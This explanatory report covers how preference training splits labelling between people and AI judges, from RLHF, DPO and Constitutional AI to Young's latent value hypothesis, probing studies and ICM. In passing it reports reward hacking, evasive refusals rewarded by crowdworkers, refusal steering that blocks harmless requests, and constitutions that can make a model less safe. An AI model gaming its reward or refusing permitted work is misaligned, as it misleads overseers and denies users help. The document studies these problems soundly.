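# Dividing preference training between human and AI feedback

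## How preference training uses human and AI labels

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of two responses is better. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good example answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field, that models which stop at these earlier stages can still give unhelpful, misleading or unsafe responses. They add that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

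Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses judgements from people, while reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses judgements from a language model. RLHF predates today's chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking non-experts to compare short stretches of behaviour. The non-experts gave feedback on less than 1% of each system's interactions. Human labels for language models are slow and expensive to collect, so developers have a practical reason to ask which of them a model could supply.

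### From a preference pair to a trained model

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a labeller's choice of the better response. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One response reads "Jacob Zuma". The other gives Cyril Ramaphosa as the president at the time of the model's last update and includes advice to check a recent source. The participant preferred the second response.

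*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes how developers collect such choices. Labellers often rate a pair on a five- or eight-point scale, from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, and developers commonly reduce the rating to a simple choice before training. The chosen response is the better of the two, but both may be wrong. The label also leaves out the reason for the choice. In the PRISM pair, the participant may have valued the correct name, the caution about dates or simply the fuller answer, and developers can separate these reasons only with a large number of other pairs.

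Developers then fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. They usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that has a single output. No label gives the correct value of this number. The labels show only which response won, so the fit needs a rule that turns two rewards into a probability of winning. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry formula:

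P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(y₁) and r(y₂) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The training loss for each pair is −log σ(d), where d is the preferred response's reward minus the other response's reward. If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 points above the Zuma answer, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13, and training moves the two rewards towards the right order.

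A reward has no meaning by itself because the formula uses only the difference between two rewards. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, since both predict the same choices.

The formula also assumes that a single reward function underlies all the labels. Real labellers differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring these differences when fitting the reward function can produce a model poorly matched to the population it should serve. It therefore helps to distinguish the labels from the target judgement that developers want them to track, such as the considered verdict of a stated group of people. A choice made by one participant or by a model is only evidence about that judgement.

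In the last step developers use the reward model to change the language model. In this setting the language model is the policy, written π: for a prompt x it gives every possible response y a probability π(y | x). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update raises the probability of responses that score well. What the developers maximise is the average, over the policy's own responses, of

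r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π₀ is the starting model, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The second term is a penalty for drift. Its average is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With β at 0.1, a response that has become twenty times more probable than it was under the starting model loses about 0.3 from its reward.

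The penalty matters because the reward model was trained only on responses similar to those of the starting model. Its scores are unreliable for very different responses, and strong optimisation tends to push the policy towards responses the reward model overrates, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Liu and colleagues list repetitive, overly long and stylistically exaggerated text among its symptoms. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

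Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. They start from a known result: the policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each response the probability π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley–Terry formula then contains nothing but probabilities from two language models. Developers can train the policy on the labelled pairs directly. With y₁ as the preferred response, they minimise the loss below, which raises the probability of y₁ relative to y₂ and has its strongest effect on pairs that the current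 policy orders wrongly:

−log σ( β log[π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)] )

### Where an AI label enters

None of these steps depends on who made the choice. In RLAIF, a language model replaces the human labeller, and the fitting and optimisation can stay the same. Liu and colleagues describe this as replacing a human comparison probability with an AI proxy. The open questions are how closely the proxy matches human judgement and how its errors affect the trained model.

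*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) sets out a format for the labelling prompt. It contains the conversation, a principle from a written list called the constitution, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and the unfinished sentence "The answer is:". Under one principle, the model should choose the response that is less harmful and that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Developers take the probabilities the labelling model assigns to (A) and (B) as the continuation and rescale them to sum to one. They can keep the result as a soft label, such as 0.6 against 0.4, or round it to a hard label that records only the preferred response.

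The order of the responses can distort these probabilities. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found this effect especially in smaller models, so they ran every pair twice, swapping the responses the second time, and averaged the results. Suppose a labelling model gives the Ramaphosa answer a probability of 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The soft label is 0.6, and the reward model's loss is −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d). This loss is smallest when the lead, d, is about 0.4, where the Bradley–Terry formula also gives 60%. A hard label would keep pushing the lead up without limit. A soft label therefore passes the labelling model's uncertainty to the reward model, which a single human choice cannot do.

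Lee and colleagues also compared the finished models. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model to the fine-tuned baseline in 71% of comparisons on summarisation and 63% on helpful dialogue. They preferred the RLHF model to the baseline in 73% and 64%, and the differences between RLAIF and RLHF were not statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of the RLAIF model's responses harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. These results come from Google's PaLM 2 models, which are now several generations old. Any division of the labelling would have to be made by kind of pair, but these results are averages over whole tasks, and two sets of labels can produce equally popular models while disagreeing on particular kinds of pair.

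*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook that contains Lambert's chapter, presents constitutional AI as one of a wider family of techniques. AI feedback began with choices between pairs of responses and later spread to model evaluation and rewards based on written rubrics.

### The division in Constitutional AI

Anthropic first trained its assistant with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, was the first paper to explicitly divide the labelling, with people labelling pairs for helpfulness and a model labelling pairs for harmlessness.

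The process began with an assistant that Anthropic had trained on human helpfulness labels alone. The researchers gave it 182,831 prompts likely to draw out harmful answers. People had written 42,496 and a model had generated the rest. The assistant answered each prompt, criticised its answer using a principle drawn at random from a set of sixteen, and rewrote it. It did this critique and revision four times for each prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.

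For the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each of the same prompts, and a separate pretrained model labelled each pair, again under a randomly drawn principle. The researchers trained one reward model on these 182,831 AI labels and 135,296 human labels on helpfulness, then optimised the policy against it. They found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When the labelling model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. The researchers limited them to between 40% and 60% because the policy otherwise learned more extreme responses.

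Bai and colleagues chose this design partly to learn whether AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, so as to make better use of scarce human effort and prepare for systems that outperform people. They also wanted an assistant that explains its refusals, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers in the earlier data and the earlier assistant had learned to give them. Finally, a short list of principles is easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, and quicker to change because a new objective requires new wording but no new human labelling.

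Bai and colleagues write that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but left out human harmlessness labels to demonstrate the technique. They expected that a model could learn helpfulness without human labels too. The researchers still shaped the harmlessness labels by writing the principles, in what they call an ad hoc manner, and supplying worked examples of the labelling task.

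Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than the RLHF versions at a given level of helpfulness. Part of that advantage may come from a change in what counted as the better response. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier period, when workers simply picked the more harmless response, which probably favoured evasion. The crowdworkers who compared the finished models were told to prefer answers that engaged with the request and explained the objection. The researchers could also reword the principles behind the AI labels to discourage overreaction and accusation, but the old human labels stayed the same. Reward hacking still occurred with AI labels. After too much training, the assistant added stock phrases to most of its answers to hostile prompts, assuring users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

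These experiments describe past practice, using 2022 models of up to 52 billion parameters. Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The later discussion of ways to divide the labelling covers what developers have disclosed about their current practice.

### Young's conjecture

*Constitutional AI* drew its line between two qualities of a response. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, proposes a different line, which depends on how often a value distinction appears in pretraining text. He starts from a puzzle. In RLAIF a model can train on its own labels, so no new information seems to enter, and yet the model improves. His explanation is that pretraining leaves a model with representations of human values that it does not fully use when it generates text. A constitution elicits them, which is to say that it gets the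 model to use them in its judgements. From this he derives a view of how human and AI labels fit together. It contains three claims, and each could be true without the others:

- Pretrained models already encode the common value distinctions, such as toxic against non-toxic or helpful against unhelpful, and AI labels can bring them out.
- Rare distinctions, nuanced judgements and norms that emerged after pretraining need human labels, because the model encodes them poorly or not at all.
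- The information from the two sources is approximately additive: both labels together tell about as much about the target judgement as the sum of what each tells alone.

A distinction is encoded if it can be read from the model's internal representations. The next section describes the formal model behind this idea. Young counts helpful versus unhelpful among the distinctions that AI labels can handle, but in 2022 Bai and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness. The success of their assistant therefore doesn't test Young's dividing line between human and AI labels.

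Young would use human labels for novel ethical dilemmas, culture-specific norms and shifts in values after training. He would also use them to correct systematic biases, which are errors that recur in the same direction and so do not average out with more labels. This last use fits the division less neatly. A model could encode a common distinction and still label it with a consistent bias, for example towards longer answers, and people would then have to label common pairs as well as rare ones.

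Additivity is a stronger claim than the other two and does not follow from them. If a person and a model always made the same choice, the second label would add nothing to the first. If the model made consistent errors on one kind of pair, a few human labels could reveal the pattern and make all the model's other labels more useful, so the two sources together would provide more information than the sum of what each provides alone. Young offers additivity as a conjecture in his discussion section.

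Young reports no new experiments, which he acknowledges as a limitation. His theorems rest on simplifying assumptions, and his evidence consists of findings that other researchers had already published. He writes that AI feedback can handle "the 95% of cases" in which pretraining knowledge suffices. He did not measure this share, and he names no dataset, method of counting cases or criterion for when pretraining knowledge suffices. The share would also depend on which prompts were counted, since everyday requests for help and questions about disputed local customs would give very different figures.

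## What it means for a pretrained model to encode a value distinction

Young bases his division of the labelling on what he calls the latent value hypothesis, which holds that pretraining encodes human values in a model as directions in its representation space. A representation is the list of numbers, often thousands long, that a model computes internally as it reads text. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each number, and the weighted sum of the numbers is a single score. If the hypothesis is right, at least one such score rises with the quality of a response by human standards, even in a model that has only learned to predict text.

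### Presence, elicitation, use and correctness

Suppose a user asks how to read their partner's messages without the partner finding out. One response, the spyware answer, explains how to install a hidden monitoring app. The other, the advice answer, declines to help with secret access and suggests ways to raise the suspicion openly. Suppose also that the target judgement favours the advice answer because the spyware answer would harm the partner. The claim that a model "knows" this could mean any of the following:

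- The distinction is present if some score computed from the model's representations separates answers like these two.
- A prompt elicits it if the model labels the advice answer as better when it receives a principle about avoiding harm.
- The model uses it unprompted if, without any such principle, it tends to write advice answers.
- It is the right distinction if the score or label follows harm to the partner, as the target group judges it, and not something that often accompanies harmless answers, such as apologetic wording.

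A model can encode a distinction that prompting doesn't fully elicit. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared asking models directly which of two texts was better with using probes, small classifiers that read a model's representations without changing the model. For each pair of texts, the probe read the difference between the model's representations of the judging prompt completed with "1" and with "2". Even probes fitted without human labels matched human raters better than direct prompting did, in every model except the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. All the models had already been through post-training, however, so the result doesn't establish what they had encoded from pretraining alone.

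A probe can also find a different property from the one its builders intended. *The Value Axis* (2026) presents one direction as a general representation of value. Using DPO to train models to pick one particular word from a list raised that word's score on the axis, even in ordinary sentences. The paper says this fits an axis that reflects the assistant's confidence in its own course rather than the desirability of the word. Such an axis could score the advice answer highly just because the model usually writes such answers.

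### Young's linear model

Young puts the hypothesis into a model with three directions. The first equation defines the target:

S(x, y) = ⟨h(x, y), v\*⟩ + ε(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the representation of response y to prompt x, and the angle brackets mean that matching coordinates are multiplied and the products added. S is the target judgement expressed as a number, which Young calls the true safety of the response. The direction v\* captures as much of S as the representation contains. The remainder, ε, is noise that has an average of zero and is independent of h.

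The generation direction, w, describes what the starting model tends to write: log P(y | x) = ⟨h(x, y), w⟩ + g(x), where g(x) depends only on the prompt. The constitution direction, v_c, describes how the model labels pairs with the constitution in its prompt. It labels y₁ as better than y₂ with probability σ(⟨h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂), v_c⟩), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with ⟨h, v_c⟩ as the reward. Here v\* represents the distinction present in the model, v_c the one the constitution elicits, and w the one the model uses unprompted. A constitution elicits the right distinction to the extent that v_c points the same way as v\*.

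The effect of training follows from the result behind DPO, in which the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log P_RLAIF(y | x) = ⟨h, w⟩ + (1/β)⟨h, v_c⟩ + constant = ⟨h, w + λv_c⟩ + constant, with λ = 1/β

Training on the model's own labels therefore moves the generation direction from w to w + λv_c, and the move is larger when the penalty is weaker.

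Young measures alignment as the average of S over the responses a policy writes. For small λ, training shifts the average representation by λΣ_w v_c, where Σ_w is the covariance matrix of the representations of the starting model's responses. The average of S therefore changes by approximately λ⟨Σ_w v_c, v\*⟩, and training helps if

⟨Σ_w v_c, v\*⟩ > 0

This quantity is the covariance between the constitution's score and the encoded part of the target, over the responses the model writes. It can be negative even when v_c points partly towards v\*. Suppose the first coordinate measures safety and the second courtesy. The target is safety alone, v\* = (1, 0), and a principle that rewards both activates v_c = (0.6, 0.8). If the model is friendly when it helps with spyware and curt when it refuses, the two coordinates might have a correlation of −0.9. With each coordinate's variance equal to 1,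 the covariance is then 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.12, and training on these labels makes the model less safe.

The condition describes only the start of training. With β at 0.1, λ is 10, which is not small unless the constitution's scores barely differ between responses. The covariance also changes as the policy changes, so a constitution that helps at first may later stop helping. Young shows that a similar condition holds when S is a smooth nonlinear function of h, but not for qualities that are best in moderation, such as formality.

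### A constitution that helps and one that harms

Young illustrates the model in two dimensions, with v\* = (1, 0) and λ = 1. The starting model has w = (0.1, 0.995), so its generation direction is almost unrelated to safety. One constitution activates (0.95, 0.31), which is close to v\*, and another activates (−0.8, 0.6), which points away from it. The last column of the table applies his numbers to the phone example. It gives the probability that the model writes the advice answer rather than the spyware answer, assuming that the advice answer is one unit safer and the two are otherwise equal.

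| Model | Generation direction | Cosine with v\* | Probability of the advice answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0.1, 0.995) | 0.10 | 52% |
| After training with the helpful constitution | (1.05, 1.305) | 0.63 | 74% |
| After training with the harmful constitution | (−0.7, 1.595) | −0.40 | 33% |

Young calls harmful constitutions adversarial and offers a theorem that they exist. The proof assumes that some prompt can activate a direction opposed to v\*. Young considers this assumption mild because pretraining text includes forums where people endorse manipulation, deception and violence.

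*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this assumption. The paper describes a probe that predicts which tasks a model prefers. In Gemma-3-27B, the probe scored benign versions of tasks above harmful ones when the model played its usual assistant role, and harmful versions above benign ones when it played an "evil" persona. Changing the prompt can therefore reverse which kind of content scores higher. The experiment did not train a model on the evil persona's labels, so it does not show how much damage such training would do.

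Young thinks accidental harm is a more realistic concern than a malicious constitution, which requires access to the training pipeline. He suggests principles about authenticity or not being "preachy" could favour harmful answers without anyone noticing. In the phone example, a principle against lecturing the user could favour the spyware answer. He recommends testing each constitution by its effect on the trained model, since reading it is not enough.

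A constitution can also improve one value while damaging another. If the model's responses vary equally in every direction, and the angle between the helpfulness and harmlessness directions is θ, the constitutions that improve both fill an arc of 180° − θ in the plane of those two directions. This arc covers a third of the directions in the plane when θ is 60°, and a sixth when θ is 120°.

### Encoding quality and label accuracy

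Young defines encoding quality, ρ, by ρ² = Var(⟨h, v\*⟩) / Var(S), the share of the variance in S that the representation captures. At ρ = 1 the representation determines the target judgement, and at ρ = 0 a linear score contains no information about it. Even a perfect constitution, with v_c = v\*, can use only the part of S that the representation encodes, so ρ limits how well RLAIF can perform.

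Young derives the ceiling for a choice between two responses. If their true scores are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ_S, picking the better one every time gives an average of σ_S/√π, or about 0.56σ_S above the mean. Picking the one with the higher encoded score gives ρσ_S/√π. The shortfall is

(1 − ρ)σ_S/√π

At ρ = 0.8 this is about 0.11σ_S, so the labels secure 80% of the gain that perfect labels would.

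Preference data consists of choices, so it is useful to convert ρ into the share of pairs labelled correctly. For Gaussian scores, a standard result gives the probability that the encoded score and the true score put two responses in the same order:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

| ρ | Share of pairs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 95% |

A high correlation still leaves many wrong labels. Most of them fall on close pairs, where a mistake loses little. Labels that are 80% accurate can therefore secure 80% of the possible gain, while random labels would be 50% accurate and secure none of it.

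Young states the ceiling for trained policies in general but proves it only for two responses, and says the extension follows "by standard arguments". The two-response case describes the labelling of a single preference pair. The size of the shortfall depends on how strongly the policy selects. With ρ at 0.8, choosing the best of 10 responses by encoded score falls short by about 0.31σ_S, and choosing the best of 100 by about 0.50σ_S. A policy under a very strong KL penalty barely moves from its starting point whatever the labels, so its shortfall can be smaller than the formula gives.

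ρ is difficult to estimate for a real model. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, fitted probes to Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small model, using pairs from Anthropic's human preference data. A linear probe picked the reply a person had preferred in 61.5% of held-out pairs, and a small nonlinear network in 64.9%. Always picking the longer reply matched the person's choice in 51.8%. Under the Gaussian formula, the two probe results correspond to ρ values of about 0.35 and 0.45.

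These values could be too low, because each label records one person's choice and the target may be a group's considered verdict. If those choices matched the target only 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the probe's, then 61.5% agreement with the choices would mean about 69% agreement with the target, and ρ would be about 0.57. A better probe might also give higher values.

Errors in the test can push the estimate much further the other way. The first version of Kirin's paper reported 84.5% for the linear probe and 95.2% for a larger evaluator, which would have implied ρ values of about 0.88 and 0.99. Kirin had tested the linear probe on data derived from its own training pairs. The evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the test always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin reran the evaluator's test, accuracy was 94.9%, but it fell to 19.2% when the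 replies were swapped.

### How a model can improve on its own labels

Processing a signal cannot add information about its source (the data processing inequality), so a model that trains on its own labels cannot end up with more information about the target than its representations and the constitution already provided. In Young's model, the language model doesn't need more information, because training leaves v\* and ρ unchanged and turns the generation direction towards information that the language model was hardly using. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from outside ethics that pretrained models can match or beat their instruction-tuned versions when given enough attempts at a problem.

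People supply a small amount of decisive information when they choose a constitution. Young overlooks this when he writes that no new information enters the system. In his example, the helpful and harmful constitutions act on the same model with the same ρ but produce opposite results.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain self-improvement as "sharpening". They start from the observation that models are often better at checking an answer than at producing one. Finding the most likely response can be extremely hard to compute, while calculating the likelihood of a given response is easy. Sharpening trains the model to directly produce responses that score highly on a self-reward, which is a score the model can compute for itself.

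In their theoretical analysis, the self-reward is the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives the response. The best policy under a KL penalty then gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

When β is 1, this squares the starting probabilities and rescales them. If there are two possible responses and one starts at 60%, it moves to 69%.

In Young's terms, this kind of sharpening sets v_c equal to w, which lengthens the generation direction without turning it. In his example, it would raise the probability of the advice answer only from 52% to 55%. If the starting model favoured the spyware answer, sharpening would strengthen that preference. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a "tacit assumption" that the most likely response is a useful one.

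Their experiments used reasoning tasks, where this assumption can be checked against an answer key. They sampled 50 responses to each question and fine-tuned the model on the most likely one. Accuracy rose by about 19% for Phi3.5-Mini on one set of mathematics problems and by about 2% on an easier set, compared with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next word. The researchers had chosen combinations of model and task that already looked promising. In separate tests without fine-tuning, choosing among more samples sometimes lowered accuracy, either because a weak model's likelihoods were a poor guide to correctness or because the most likely responses were short and left out the reasoning.

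The line between sharpening and Young's hypothesis is less clear than he suggests when he presents the first as an account of tasks with verifiable answers and the second as an account of values. Huang and colleagues point out that a model's verdict under a judging prompt can also serve as the self-reward, which would make constitutional labelling a form of sharpening. The two accounts still differ about the obstacle, since in the theory of sharpening good responses are hard to find, while in Young's model the generation direction points somewhere else.

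Both accounts depend on the self-reward rising with quality. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) measures this as a generation–verification gap, which is positive when a verifier's pick from several answers is correct more often than a single generated answer. It reports a positive gap on three test datasets when the verifier was a majority vote among the model's own answers. *Mind the Gap* (2024) adds that the responses must vary, since the verifier has nothing to choose between if the model always writes the same answer. The phone example has no answer key, so the comparison would need judgements from the target group.

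### Whether a constitution points at the target

Young also argues that judging under a constitution uses more value information than ordinary generation does, a difference he calls the generation–judgment gap. If a fraction η of pretraining text concerns values, he takes the alignment of w with v\* to be about η. He assumes that the constitution's alignment with v\* is close to 1, because people write constitutions to ask about values directly. The gap is then about 1 − η, which would be 0.99 if 1% of the text concerned values.

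Almost all of this gap comes from the assumption about the constitution. If its alignment were 0.3, the gap would be 0.29. The estimate for w is also loose, because the share of text on a subject does not determine the angle between two directions in a model. Young acknowledges that his framework cannot predict which direction a given text will activate. In an appendix he treats this as a separate bottleneck, because even at ρ = 1 there may be no wording that brings out the right judgement. Maiya and colleagues found that probes outperformed direct prompting. An ordinary judging prompt therefore left readable information unused, which suggests that the bottleneck is real.

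RLAIF can still work without a large gap. The improvement condition requires only a positive covariance between the constitution's score and the target, so a mediocre constitution can help. How much it helps, and on which kinds of pairs, still has to be measured.

### Random noise and consistent bias

The ceiling assumes that the missing part of the target is random noise, but a labelling model's errors may be systematic. If the model consistently favours friendly answers, its constitution direction is v\* + b, where b points towards friendliness, and more labels only make the estimate of v\* + b more precise. Calculating the ceiling from ρ alone would not reveal this bias, because the ceiling assumes the best possible constitution.

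*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent differences of this sort in ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of pretrained models. The researchers had each reward model score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement and freedom relatively higher, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. The same difference appeared in the pretrained models' word probabilities, and in reward models the researchers trained on both families with identical preference data and settings.

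Two models that differ in a consistent direction cannot both match the same target, so at least one has a bias that its preference data did not remove. The experiment does not show which family is closer to any group's values, and it used one-word answers, which are very different from ordinary conversation.

Young expects ρ to rise with model size, citing Lee and colleagues, who got better results with larger labelling models. But greater size may not remove a bias of this kind. Christian and colleagues compared 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models. In all of them, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the difference generally grew with model size.

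### Refusal directions in base models

Young's main evidence that pretraining alone creates v\* comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). In each of 13 chat models, they averaged the representations of harmful instructions and of harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. Erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Young writes that the direction can be found "even in base models", which have had only pretraining.

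The evidence about base models comes from an appendix and is more limited. Arditi and colleagues took the direction from a chat model, ran harmful and harmless instructions through the corresponding base model, and measured how closely its representations matched that direction. In the four models they show, the match was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They ran the erasing and adding experiments only on chat models, and they note that base models do not refuse harmful requests. They conclude that safety training repurposes a representation that already exists. In this report's terms, the base model encodes the distinction between harmful and harmless requests but does not use it to refuse.

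*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained models more directly by extracting directions from each. The directions that separate true statements from false ones were very similar in the two models. The refusal directions differed. One taken from a post-trained model worked on the base model, but one taken from the base model had limited effect on the post-trained model. This is compatible with the appendix by Arditi and colleagues, since a base model can respond to a direction that researchers would not have found from the base model alone. The result counts against Young's simpler picture, in which pretraining fixes the direction and safety training only connects it to the model's output.

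Refusal is also an imperfect proxy for harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that the two are not always strongly correlated inside a model, and that steering a model along the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction has opposite effects in a test designed to distinguish them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 types of refusal and finds distinct directions, with safety refusals closer to one another than to refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

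Another mismatch with Young's model is that its v\* scores a response to a prompt, whereas Arditi and colleagues measured representations of the instruction, before the model had written any response. The spyware answer and the advice answer reply to the same request, so a direction that scores only the request gives both the same score and cannot be used to label the pair.

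## Value distinctions models make without human labels

Tests on whole preference pairs give more direct evidence of what a model can judge than directions that score only the request. The model picks the better of two responses or marks a claim as true or false, and researchers score its answers against human verdicts. People still describe the task, but the model gets few or no human labels to learn from.

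### Pretrained models as judges in 2022

Before using AI labels for harmlessness, Bai and colleagues checked whether language models could recognise the better reply. Their test had 438 conversations, each with two possible final replies. They had written and ranked 221 of these for earlier work on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models could already get well over 90% of those right, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harmlessness. In some of the new pairs, an evasive reply is ranked below one that is both harmless and helpful.

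Reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels chose the reply they scored higher, while pretrained models answered each pair as a multiple-choice question. The larger pretrained models were significantly more accurate when they reasoned in writing before answering, and averaging over five such attempts improved accuracy slightly further. The largest model tested had 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues expected, based on the trend with model size, that larger pretrained models would be competitive with the reward models.

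The correct answers were the researchers' rankings, but the reward models had learned from crowdworkers, who tended to reward evasion. A reward model that learned those preferences accurately would lose points on pairs where the researchers ranked the evasive response lower. In some runs the judge was an assistant already trained on human helpfulness labels, so those runs do not test pretraining alone.

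### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

A pretrained model often does badly when asked to judge a single example, because it has learned to continue text and not to follow instructions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels a whole dataset together. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. Labels that follow one concept the model already has, such as truthfulness, should be easy to predict from one another.

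Each item is a claim that the model labels true or false. A preference pair becomes two claims, one stating that response A is better and the other that response B is better. ICM gives a set of labelled items, D, the score

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled items) − I(D)

Here xᵢ is an item and yᵢ is its label. The sum is called mutual predictability. To calculate each term, the researchers put the other labelled items in the prompt and take the probability the model gives yᵢ. I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α sets how much predictability counts relative to consistency.

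Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another says the opposite. The other two make the same opposing claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Labels that favour honesty and correct code fit a single idea of harmlessness. If the model gives each of these labels a probability of 0.9 given the other three, the sum of the logarithms is about −0.4. Labels that favour honesty but also cheating fit together poorly. If each has a probability of 0.3, the sum is about −4.8.

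Scoring labels only by their predictability would also favor marking every claim true, because identical labels are easy to predict. The consistency rules prevent this by forbidding marking two different answers to the same factual question as true, or ranking both A above B and B above A in a preference pair.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

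1. It gives random labels to a few items, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It draws another item, which may already have a label, and gives it the label the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, it accepts the change with probability exp(−d/T), and then returns to step 2.

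The temperature, T, starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. Accepting some worse labels early helps the search recover from a bad start. With the paper's settings, the search accepts a 5-point drop in score 61% of the time at the first step and about 6% of the time at the hundredth.

The repair step is necessary because the penalty for contradictions is small. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so removing one adds 2 points. At the usual starting value of α = 50, raising one label's probability from 90% to 94% adds slightly more. After the search, the researchers fine-tune the pretrained model on the resulting labels.

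### Truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness

Wen and colleagues tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They used Alpaca, a dataset of user requests with two responses each, to test helpfulness and harmlessness together. The table shows how accurately Llama 3.1 70B judged new items after fine-tuning on labels from different sources.

| Source of training labels | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
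|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own answers | 92.0% | – |
| One person per pair | – | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 68.0% |

On Alpaca, the correct answer was the majority verdict of four people, while the human training labels came from one person per pair. ICM therefore beat noisy individual labels, and labels from a careful group might have done better. The lead is also modest given that, with 933 test items, sampling error alone is about 1.5 percentage points for each figure.

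In another test, Wen and colleagues corrupted correct labels at random until they were as accurate as ICM's. The model did better with the ICM labels. The researchers suspect these labels fit the model's understanding of the task more closely. If so, the mistakes in ICM labels are partly systematic.

In a follow-up, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM matter. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the performance gap between asking it directly and prompting it with many correct labels. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example brought the model within a percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. A random label contains no information about which response is better, so the example can only have clarified the task and its format. This is good evidence for Young's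 claim that pretrained models already encode common distinctions, which mainly need to be elicited.

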